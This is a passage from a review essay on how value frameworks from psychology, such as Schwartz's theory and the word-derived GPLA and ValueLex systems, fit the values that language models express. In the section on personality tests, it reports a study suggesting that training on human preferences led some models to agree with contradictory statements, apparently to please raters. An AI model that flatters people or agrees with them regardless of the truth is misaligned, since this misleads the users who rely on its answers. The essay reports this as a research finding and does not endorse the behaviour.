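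Ye and colleagues call some of these correlations strong when they interpret the factors, but describe the correlations as "only weak to moderate" when they defend their use of steering prompts based on Schwartz's values. They treat this as evidence that the prompts did not determine the result. But one correlation is −0.78, which is strong by any usual standard.

Some of the overlap is automatic, because both sets of scores come from the same scorer and partly from the same words. Stimulation, conformity and tradition are among the 24 Risk-Taking words, and achievement is one of the six Self-Competence words. Self-Competence's alpha implies that a typical word in the factor should correlate at about 0.68 with the average of all six. Achievement's correlation of 0.66 therefore shows little more than that it is one of those words.

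Rationality is the best candidate for a new value. Ye and colleagues stress that none of its correlations with Schwartz's values reaches 0.5, and they connect this with language models being more rational than people in many situations. Low correlations cannot support that connection, because they show only that subjects' scores for Rationality vary somewhat independently of their scores for Schwartz's values, not how rational the subjects are.

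The four Rationality words also form a rather unreliable scale, which lowers its correlations with other measures. The usual correction, dividing by the square root of the scale's alpha, raises Rationality's correlation with universalism from 0.47 to 0.55, above the 0.5 cut-off. A combination of several Schwartz values might predict Rationality even better. Rationality is probably distinct from any single Schwartz value, but the cut-off makes it look more distinct than it is.

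GPLA also lacks a factor for power. Power has no correlation stronger than −0.35 with any factor, and none of the 92 published words names wealth, authority or control over others. If a model wrote answers that favoured gaining power, its five GPLA scores would show this only indirectly. For AI safety, this omission is more serious than the lack of a logic factor would be in Schwartz's theory.

### Subjects steered by the rival theory

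Ye and colleagues took 19 of their 21 prompts from Schwartz's refined theory, so 627 of the 693 subjects (90%) answered under a prompt based on one of his values. Only 33 had the neutral prompt. No published critique seems to have examined how this affects the comparison between the two systems.

The prompts probably strengthen the correlations between GPLA's factors and Schwartz's values. Nine of them, which account for 297 subjects, steer towards either openness or conservation, so they shift scores on Risk-Taking and on Schwartz's openness-versus-conservation dimension in the same direction. The correlation of −0.78 between Risk-Taking and security may therefore reflect the choice of prompts as much as the models.

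Steering probably helped Schwartz's values in the test of fit, because it made the subjects differ in the ways his theory describes. GPLA might do relatively better with other subjects, but its factors might also change, because they came from the same steered subjects.

The wording of the prompts could also matter. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which compares value-prompted language models with human data, warns that the exact wording of such prompts may substantially affect how closely the models match humans. A study that steered models with occupations or everyday personalities, without naming any of Schwartz's values, would show which of GPLA's factors still appear.

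The existing 33 subjects with the neutral prompt are too few for a new factor analysis of 92 words, but enough for a rough check that could confirm a strong correlation. If they are treated as independent, a correlation of −0.78 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.89 to −0.60. The interval for Rationality's correlation of 0.47 with universalism would run from 0.15 to 0.70, which is too wide to settle whether the factor is new.

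### The missing competitor

GPLA differs from Schwartz's theory in two ways. Ye and colleagues built it from words instead of theory, and from AI text instead of human values. If it does fit language models better, either difference could be the reason. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to also test a third structure, built from human words. Nobody seems to have raised this problem in print either.

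The five factors that De Raad and colleagues found across Dutch, German and Spanish would be a suitable human system to compare with GPLA's. GPLA's system also has five, so the number of dimensions would no longer give either an advantage. GPV can score text for any value a researcher names, so the safety and training tests would be easy to repeat with them. If the human factors did as well as GPLA's, building the system from AI text would have brought no measurable benefit.

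Researchers could also run GPLA on human writing, such as the blogs from the GPV study, and use the resulting factors to predict the safety of language models. This would change only the source of the text.

Ye and colleagues also left out the most obvious rival, ValueLex. They criticise it because nobody has evaluated its reliability, validity or usefulness, but they did not run their own three tests on its three dimensions.

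### Two AI lexicons, two structures

Even without such a test, the published word groups show that ValueLex and GPLA disagree about how language models' values are organised. Five of the words that Biedma and colleagues give as typical of their groups also appear among GPLA's 92:

| Word | Dimension in ValueLex | Factor and loading in GPLA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Competence | Social Responsibility, 0.485 |
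| Knowledge | Competence | Social Responsibility, 0.596 |
| Accessibility | Integrity | Social Responsibility, 0.729 |
| Justice | Integrity | Social Responsibility, 0.746 |
| Unbiased | Integrity | Social Responsibility, 0.777 |

GPLA puts all five in a single factor, Social Responsibility. That factor also includes empathy, whose ValueLex counterpart, "empathetic", belongs to the third dimension, Character. Social Responsibility therefore contains words from every ValueLex dimension. The two systems differ most clearly on accuracy, which ValueLex groups with skill and GPLA groups with equity and empathy.

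The similar names of ValueLex's Competence and GPLA's Self-Competence are misleading. Competence is about doing a job well, whereas Self-Competence is closer to ambition.

Differences in method explain at least part of the disagreement. ValueLex grouped words by whether they appeared in the same lists and by similarity of meaning, while GPLA correlated scores for advice. Social Responsibility may also be partly a general factor, which would group words that have little else in common. Different models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Tulu 2 and Baichuan. Researchers who study human values would measure the disagreement with congruence coefficients, but Biedma and colleagues published no loadings to compare.

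## Do human value frameworks already describe language models well?

ValueLex and GPLA reach different conclusions about how language models' values are organised, so a well-tested human framework may still be the better choice. Whether such a framework fits depends on whether it is meant to cover the values that models express, reproduce how those values correlate, or predict what models do. A framework can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a long list of labels can cover everything a model writes without showing which values conflict.

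### Do a model's answers correlate as people's do?

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) used Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of nineteen values, to test whether language models' values correlate with one another as humans' do. Each item describes a fictional person, and the model rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to itself, answering all 57 items in one conversation. Rozen and colleagues ran 300 such conversations for each of five prompts, at two temperatures, with six models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1.

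For each combination of model, prompt and temperature, they correlated the nineteen values across the 300 conversations and drew a map with multidimensional scaling. They then rotated it to match the human map from Schwartz's 49 cultural groups as closely as possible. The squared distances that remain measure the misfit. A misfit of 0 means the two maps are identical, and two unrelated maps of nineteen values would average about 0.92.

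| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Average misfit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Demographic | An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.39 | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Persona | A short description of a person, written by the model | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | One value that the person holds | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.23 |

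With the basic prompt, GPT-4's map matched the human one no better than chance. The value anchor is an instruction to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Rozen and colleagues took these phrases from a different questionnaire, so that the prompt wouldn't repeat an item the model had to rate. Value anchoring gave the best match in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature, and tied for best in another.

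Results from the basic prompt can't show that a model's default values lack a human structure. Running the prompt 300 times is like giving one person the same questionnaire 300 times. The answers differ mostly by chance, so the correlations mostly reflect noise. Rozen and colleagues found very little variation under this prompt, and for one Gemma model some values did not vary at all. They also found that models answered items for the same value inconsistently, which is a more serious problem because those items should agree even within one conversation.

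To find a default structure, researchers need to correlate values across many different models under a neutral prompt. Ye and colleagues did this on a small scale in the GPV study. The value scores of 17 models roughly followed Schwartz's circle when measured from text, but not when measured by questionnaire.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* has the same difficulty. It compares how 35 people and 12 models sorted 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's nineteen values. The researchers derived the human structure from differences between people, but each model's structure from ten sorts by that model. Some models sorted the statements almost identically every time. The researchers report that the match with the human structure varied between model families, and that a model could match well overall but poorly for particular groups of values. Both results may partly reflect random variation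 between each model's sorts.

### Why value anchoring produces a circle

Rozen and colleagues also examined how anchoring a model to one value in the prompt changes its answers about the others. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and scores fell further with distance around the circle. In five of the six models, the average scores followed a smooth wave. This pattern is close to what Schwartz's theory predicts.

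Such a wave is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose value i lies at angle θᵢ, and an anchor at angle θₖ changes its score by a·cos(θᵢ − θₖ). If the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between values i and j across all the anchors is

r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

With nineteen values, neighbours would correlate at 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart at about 0, and values on opposite sides at nearly −1. GPLA's steering prompts were based on the same nineteen values. The anchoring result is therefore good evidence against Ye and colleagues' view that such prompts do not bias the structure.

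It also shows that models have learned which values tend to go together in people. They could have learned this from stories and conversations, or from descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Either way, a model that can play a person with coherent values may not organise its own default priorities the same way.

The anchors don't explain everything, though. For Gemma 2 9B at the higher temperature, names alone gave a misfit of 0.12, almost the same as the anchors' 0.11. A name doesn't mention any value, so the model must have linked the values to one another without being given one to start from, although it was still imitating people.

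*Teaching Values to Machines* repeated the experiment with seven models, ten value prompts and a shorter questionnaire. The match with people ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 means identical maps. According to earlier human studies, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. To represent this group in the simulated population, the researchers included answers given without a value prompt, which raised the average match from 0.79 to 0.83.

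### Which values do models put first?

A framework can also help describe a model's value hierarchy, provided that the items measure the values they are supposed to. *Value Portrait* used human ratings to determine what each item measures. The researchers took 104 questions from chatbot conversations, an advice column and a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and also filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. An answer became an item for security, for example, if its similarity ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's security scores.

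The researchers then asked 44 models to rate the same answers and centred the scores. For most models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored highest, and power, achievement and tradition scored lowest. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored higher on benevolence than its other models.

Some of the items probably measure nothing. Pairing 520 answers with ten values gives 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs, or roughly 220, would reach 0.3 in either direction by chance. The researchers found 549, so about 40% of these may be accidental. Averaging over many items reduces the resulting error. *Lessons Without Borders* also found a similar pattern with another method. Story morals written by models expressed security and benevolence more often than those written by people, and power, achievement and hedonism less often.

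Human ratings also cast doubt on value labels based only on how a text reads. *Value Portrait* had people rate samples from two earlier datasets, and only 5% of the texts in one and 10% in the other matched their labels. The test was strict, since a weak but real correlation could easily fail it. Even so, people who hold a value often don't agree with texts that seem to express it. This is a problem for GPV too, because its scorer also judges what a text seems to support. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a model can recognise a value in ordinary language before asking whether it endorses that value. The study tests recognition of Schwartz's ten values using short Russian texts.

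Steering was less precise with the *Value Portrait* items than with a questionnaire. Prompting GPT-4o towards benevolence raised its benevolence score by only 0.11 but its security score by 1.08, although the two values aren't neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Benevolence may have had little room to rise, since models already score high on it.

Personas also exaggerated differences between groups. In a survey of 37,498 Europeans, people on the left scored 0.03 higher on hedonism than people on the right. When GPT-4o played the two groups, the gap was 0.74. The map comparisons in the anchoring studies would not detect this exaggeration, because they measure the shape of the structure, not the strength of the conflicts.

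### Models among survey respondents

*Do LLMs Have Values?* compares 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to religion, politics, economics and social life. The models answered 242 of the survey's questions under 625 descriptions of their circumstances. The researchers coded each question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, which gave every model and person a score on each value.

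Most models were unlike the average person. Among the 22 models listed individually, the mean distance from the human average was 0.95 for the twelve closed models (the paper gives 0.98) and 0.75 for the ten open ones, compared with a human baseline of 0.53. The researchers also sorted people into five types. Nine of the twelve closed models were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine are OpenAI models, so this result is stronger evidence about OpenAI's models than about closed models in general.

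The models also differ from one another on Schwartz's values. Their distances from the human average range from 0.41 for a small Hunyuan model to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the human framework, because a framework that gave every model the same profile would be useless for comparing them.

The researchers' stronger claim, that models lie outside the range of human values, is less well supported. Six of the 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, are closer to the human average than the centre of the rarest human type is. The researchers also point out that most models are further from their closest country than the two most different countries are from each other (0.484). But a country's profile combines thousands of people whose differences largely cancel out. Since the human baseline for individuals is 0.53, many ordinary people would probably also be more than 0.484 from their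 closest country.

The three studies also disagree about what models value most:

| Study | Models | Material | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues | GPT-4, basic prompt | Questionnaire | Conformity to rules (1st of 19) | Caring for close others (18th) |
| *Value Portrait* | Most of 44 models | Ratings of realistic answers | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Power, achievement, tradition |
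| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | Nine of 12 closed models | Survey questions on attitudes | Stimulation | – |

Benevolence, which includes caring for close others, ranks near the bottom in one study and at the top in another. The studies used different models, but their different questions probably explain more of the disagreement. All three studies used Schwartz's values, so replacing his framework wouldn't by itself remove the disagreement.

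Value Compass Benchmarks lets users switch between ValueLex's dimensions and human frameworks, which gives another reason to think that questions matter. Yao and colleagues don't report whether the choice of framework changes how the models compare, or which framework predicts behaviour best.

The choice of questions affected how much the models' scores differed. Four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had almost the same scores on Schwartz's values when given a fixed set of questions, but clearly different scores when given questions generated by software. Some of this difference comes from the method, since the software looks for questions on which models differ.

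### What Claude expresses in ordinary use

The best case for a separate AI framework comes from real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values that seemed to guide each answer. For example, if a user complained that their job suited them poorly and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The models produced 3,307 different labels.

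The five most common values are helpfulness (found in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, which together make up nearly 24% of all mentions. Huang and colleagues sorted the value labels into practical, epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal domains. Practical and epistemic values account for more than half of the mentions. Few of the human frameworks they examined include anything like "logical coherence", and the researchers suggest that AI systems may need their own frameworks.

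They also found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's ten values, though some matches are loose, such as stimulation with intellectual curiosity and with playfulness. All ten values therefore seem to appear in Claude's answers, but they leave out much of what Claude expresses most often.

The five domains don't show how the values are related in Schwartz's sense. Huang and colleagues formed them with k-means clustering of embeddings, which groups labels with similar meanings. Biedma and colleagues did the same in part for ValueLex. Two labels can share a domain even if answers that express more of one usually express less of the other. A psycholexical study would need scores for each value from many different subjects, but 91% of these conversations came from a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study shows which values Claude expresses, but it can't confirm or refute Schwartz's circle.

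It is also unclear how many of these values are specific to AI. Huang and colleagues also extracted the values that users stated. Six values are among the ten most common for both Claude and users: authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, thoroughness and accuracy. Claude sometimes repeats a user's value, which explains part of the overlap. But many users come to Claude for work, where people care about clarity and accuracy too. Questionnaires about guiding principles in life are unlikely to elicit these work values. Much of the difference between Claude's values and Schwartz's may therefore come from the setting.

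Epistemic values are the most convincing gap in Schwartz's framework. GPLA's Rationality factor, which came from different models and a different method, points to the same gap. But such values may not be unique to AI, since Austrian value words also produced a factor called intellectualism.

### Do human values predict what models do?

There is less evidence about behaviour. *Teaching Values to Machines* tested whether values are related to behaviour in models as they are in people. The researchers prompted models with a value, then gave them further questionnaires on donations, helping others, personality and everyday habits. They correlated the answers with the models' value scores and compared the results with published human correlations. Agreement between the two sets of correlations averaged 0.59. It fell to about 0.42 when the researchers replaced the value prompt with a completed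 values questionnaire.

This result is useful to psychologists who want to simulate people, but the models were playing people with assigned values, and their "behaviour" consisted of answers about what a person would do. The result therefore doesn't show that Schwartz's values predict how an unprompted model acts.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* also predicts which method would take the least effort to change a model's score on each of Schwartz's ten values: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or new pretraining. For two small models tested on a different dataset, 14 of the 20 predictions were right. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting a prompt would have been more accurate.

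GPLA's safety test is the only direct comparison covered here between a human framework and one derived from AI text, and it used answers to the safety benchmark's own prompts. A better test would use ordinary conversations, without steering prompts, to score many models on both kinds of framework. It would then use the scores to predict what the same models do in separate tasks, such as Dong and colleagues' agent tasks.

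## Does the lexical hypothesis hold for language models at all?

ValueLex and GPLA both rely on the lexical hypothesis, which psychologists proposed for people. Language models are a different case because they learned their vocabulary from people.

### Which steps fail for models

The argument for the lexical hypothesis in humans is that speakers coin words for the differences that matter in their dealings with one another. But people, not language models, coined the words in the training text, mostly to describe other people. If models differed in some way that nobody had noticed, the text would contain no word for it. Similarly, English has many words for kindness because kindness matters to English speakers, so finding the same words in a model's vocabulary is no evidence that kindness matters to the model.

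Biedma and colleagues see reason to keep the lexical hypothesis for language models, since models inherit their preferences from text in which people name values. This is plausible for values that people discuss openly. A model trained on thousands of arguments about fairness has probably learned the word and the conduct together. But models can also learn habits from text that doesn't name them. For example, a model can learn to hedge from cautiously worded sentences, even if none of them mentions caution.

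Training text isn't the only source of a model's dispositions. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. On a five-point scale, their average scores for the two kinds of statement were about 1.5 points apart, while the average gap among a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's gap was 0.6, which was within the human range. The researchers suggest that the habit may come from training on human preferences, because raters may favour models that agree with them, in which case the raters created a disposition without naming it.

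People can still find a word for such a habit once they notice it, so most values in models probably have a name or will get one. It is much riskier to infer how important a value is to a model from the number of words for it. GPLA's frequency counts only partly avoid this problem, because they also depend on the questions asked.

### Factors without respondents

Even a good list of words can produce factors that reflect what the words mean rather than what models prioritise. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, showed how much structure word meaning can produce. Saucier and Goldberg had analysed 899 sets of ratings in 1996, in which people rated themselves or others on 435 personality adjectives. Cutler and Condon put each of these adjectives into a sentence about somebody's personality, next to two blanks, instead of collecting new ratings.

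For each word, DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, represents what might fill the blanks as a list of 1,024 numbers. If "kind" and "generous" lead it to predict similar words for the blanks, their lists correlate. These numbers replaced the 899 ratings, and the rest was an ordinary principal components analysis.

Cutler and Condon found that the first three factors before rotation resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Their congruence coefficients with the factors from human ratings were 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, so only agreeableness reached 0.85, the usual minimum for fair similarity. When Cutler and Condon repeated the analysis with seven other sentences and 17 other models, the first three factors recurred with most of the sentences, but none of the models produced separate factors for emotional stability or intellect. Their study is an unreviewed draft, and they had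 tried several models and sentences before choosing the main ones.

They also report that about 96% of the statistically significant correlations in the ratings had the same sign in DeBERTa's data. This figure is too high, because the mismatches make up 4.5% of all 94,395 pairs of words, and fewer than half of those pairs had a significant correlation. The agreement must therefore be below 91%, which is still far above the 50% expected by chance.

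Cutler and Condon take the match as support for the lexical hypothesis, which predicts that the structure of a language will resemble the structure of the differences among its speakers. The match is also a reason for caution in studies of language models, because DeBERTa was completing sentences about an unspecified person, and there were no individuals whose personalities differed. If three recognisable factors can appear under these conditions, then finding recognisable factors among value words doesn't show that models have priorities organised in that way.

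Text models can also predict the correlations between people's answers to questionnaires. In *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for factor analysis without respondents, a model's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between single items and at 0.84 with those between whole scales, after correction for sampling error. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) claims that embeddings recover these dimensions about as well as human data do.

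Some of these text models, however, have learned more than the meanings of words. Wulff and Mata built one by fine-tuning an existing model on 200,000 pairs of questionnaire items and the correlations between people's answers to them. Ordinary text also contains facts about people. If writers often describe generous people as cheerful, the two words will have similar embeddings although they mean different things. Factors from embeddings may therefore describe real people quite well, but they provide no evidence about the priorities of the model that produced them.

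### Separating meaning from disposition

As a first check, researchers could extract factors from the words alone. They would compute embeddings for GPLA's 92 words, measure how similar each pair is, and analyse the similarities as if they were correlations. *semanticfa* describes this technique, called pseudo-factor analysis. Researchers could then use congruence coefficients to measure how closely these factors match GPLA's. GPLA's three tests do not include this comparison.

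The coefficients would need a baseline for chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audits language models as substitutes for survey respondents. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, the congruence between models and people averaged 0.859, but random data with the same number of items and factors averaged 0.764, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. The same caution applies to small factors like GPLA's Rationality, which has four words.

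If GPLA's factors differ from the word-only factors, the models' answers must have contributed something. A close match would be harder to interpret. Kinder models may really be more helpful, so that their dispositions follow the meanings of the words, or the match may come from the scorer, ValueLlama.

Researchers could test the scorer on texts in which two values are unrelated by design. For example, in stories about an examiner, the examiner could be kind and fair (comforting a failing student but keeping to the pass mark), kind but unfair (comforting the student and bending the rules for them), fair but unkind (keeping to the pass mark coldly), or neither (coldly marking down a student they dislike). With equal numbers of each kind of story, kindness and fairness are uncorrelated, so any correlation between their scores comes from the scorer.

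Even a small overlap in the scoring would matter. Suppose the score for each value includes a fraction c of the other value, and the two values vary equally. The scores then correlate at

r = 2c / (1 + c²).

With c = 0.3, two unrelated values correlate at 0.55. An overlap of less than 0.18 is enough for a correlation of 0.34, which is the average correlation between words in GPLA's Social Responsibility factor that Cronbach's alpha implies.

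Experiments on the models themselves would provide even stronger evidence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers can change a model and observe the effect directly, which they can rarely do with people. Researchers could train one copy of a model to be more honest, using examples unrelated to kindness, and check whether it also treats users more kindly than the original does. They would have to judge kindness by what the model does in a task, because a scorer that confuses honesty with kindness would find the expected link in any text.

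### Who counts as a subject?

A factor describes how subjects differ, so a psycholexical study needs a population. When Sühr and colleagues gave three models a 60-item personality questionnaire in 2023, they could not run a factor analysis on the plain answers, because the answers to most items did not vary even at higher temperatures. To create variation, they gave each model 100 short personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga. In another version, they left out the personas, fixed the answer to the first question and let the model continue from there.

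None of the models produced the five clear factors found in people. Llama 2's data showed two factors when the first answers were fixed. Rozen and colleagues, however, found a structure close to Schwartz's circle when they assigned each subject a value. The studies used different models and questionnaires, but the way researchers create their subjects probably explains part of the difference. Giving a model a persona makes it imitate another person without adding an individual to a population of models.

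Psychologists check whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups by testing for measurement invariance. If x stands for the answers, w for the trait and v for the group, invariance requires

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w),

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, an equally extraverted person and model should be equally likely to give any particular answer. Without invariance, the same score can mean different things in the two groups.

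Sühr and colleagues found such poor fit within each model that they could not formally compare the groups. The table gives their results for models with personas that answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

| Respondents | Average Cronbach's alpha per trait | CFI of the five-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |

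Llama 2 had the highest reliability and the worst fit. GPLA also has good alphas but a poor CFI, so the alphas only weakly support its five factors.

The human CFI comes from a different personality questionnaire and is also below the usual standard. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) uses such results to argue the opposite case, calling tests of fit and invariance "trivial and irrelevant" for judging how well models simulate personalities because human groups often fail them. The paper is right that poor fit alone can't show that a model differs from people. But researchers who interpret a score as the model's own trait still need evidence that the score measures that trait.

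More recent work has not solved the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that again failed to recover the Big Five from models' answers. It also cites evidence that translating an item can change models' scores by 5 to 20%, which is a difficulty for a method based on words in one language. The paper itself found a gap between self-reports and behaviour even with a questionnaire made for language models.

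*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that similar factor labels are not enough for comparing groups. This warning applies to the resemblance Biedma and colleagues saw between models' competence and human achievement. The 2025 paper also calls free-text methods such as GPV a promising alternative to questionnaires. These methods avoid the tendency to agree with every item, but they still need a population.

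Using many different models is better than using many personas, but models aren't independent individuals either. Sühr and colleagues note in their position paper that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained models. Suppose one developer trains all its models to be cautious and formal, while another trains for neither. Caution and formality will then correlate across the models, even if they are unrelated among each developer's own models. The averages of k model families can differ along at most k − 1 dimensions, so differences between three families can produce at most two factors, however many models each family contains. These factors would describe current models accurately, but they could disappear when a developer changes its training.

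*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tested 50 models without personas, using 45 human questionnaires and neutral prompts. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models in their questionnaire scores. Part of this component may be a shared habit of answering, such as agreeing with statements or choosing the flattering option. Still, the result suggests that unsteered models differ along fewer dimensions than GPLA's steered subjects do.

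In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI and look for the dimensions on which models actually differ. GPLA has the same aim. But Sühr and colleagues want these tests to start from a theory that data could refute, so their argument against human questionnaires doesn't support the psycholexical approach.

### Words people use about machines

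The lexical hypothesis makes more sense for the people who use AI systems than for the systems themselves. Users deal with these systems every day, notice differences between them and have reasons to talk about them. Cattell imagined chairs having words for heavy sitters. Users of AI systems are in the position of the sitters, who already describe chairs with words such as "wobbly".

Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, studied the words people use for voice assistants. The study concerns personality, not values, and predates today's chatbots. They collected adjectives in three ways:

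- 135 people described an assistant in an online survey, which gave 228 adjectives.
- 30 people tried out Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a laboratory and then described them, which gave 176.
- 30,000 online reviews of Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana gave 383.

The three lists had only 28 words in common, and 493 words appeared on just one list, so a single source would have missed much of the vocabulary. Völkel and colleagues added 339 adjectives that Goldberg had used for people, to give the Big Five a fair chance to appear. They then removed synonyms and unsuitable words, which left 349 adjectives. In an online survey, 744 people rated how typical each adjective was of Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Factor analysis gave ten factors, which explained 49% of the variance.

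| Factor | Words with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | Abusive, deceitful, combative |
| Dysfunctional | Lazy, moody, inoperable |
| Serviceable | Informative, accurate, user-friendly |
| Unstable | Nervous, rude, sloppy |
| Approachable | Peaceful, gentle, respectful |
| Social-entertaining | Humorous, playful, chatty |
| Social-inclined | Agreeable, willing, patient |
| Social-assisting | Pragmatic, diplomatic, discreet |
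| Self-conscious | Assertive, creative, proud |
| Artificial | Synthetic, robotic, monitoring |

These factors differ from the Big Five in both number and content. Words for agreeableness are spread over several of them, and "artificial" has no human counterpart. Several factors combine technical and social qualities, such as the one that groups "inoperable" with "lazy" and "moody". Some of this would not have shown up with a list made only of words for people.

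However, the 744 people rated only three assistants, and each person rated just one. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences between users, including how well the assistant worked for them. Someone whose Alexa keeps misunderstanding them may rate it badly on everything, which could be why the confrontational and unstable factors correlate at 0.64. The ten factors describe people's impressions of voice assistants better than they describe differences between the assistants.

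A similar study of values could start with the words that users and developers use to describe what chatbots prioritize. People would then rate many separately trained models on their behavior in the same tasks, and the researchers would average the ratings for each model before correlating the values. Having different people rate each value would make a rater's belief that kind systems are usually fair much less likely to create a correlation between kindness and fairness.
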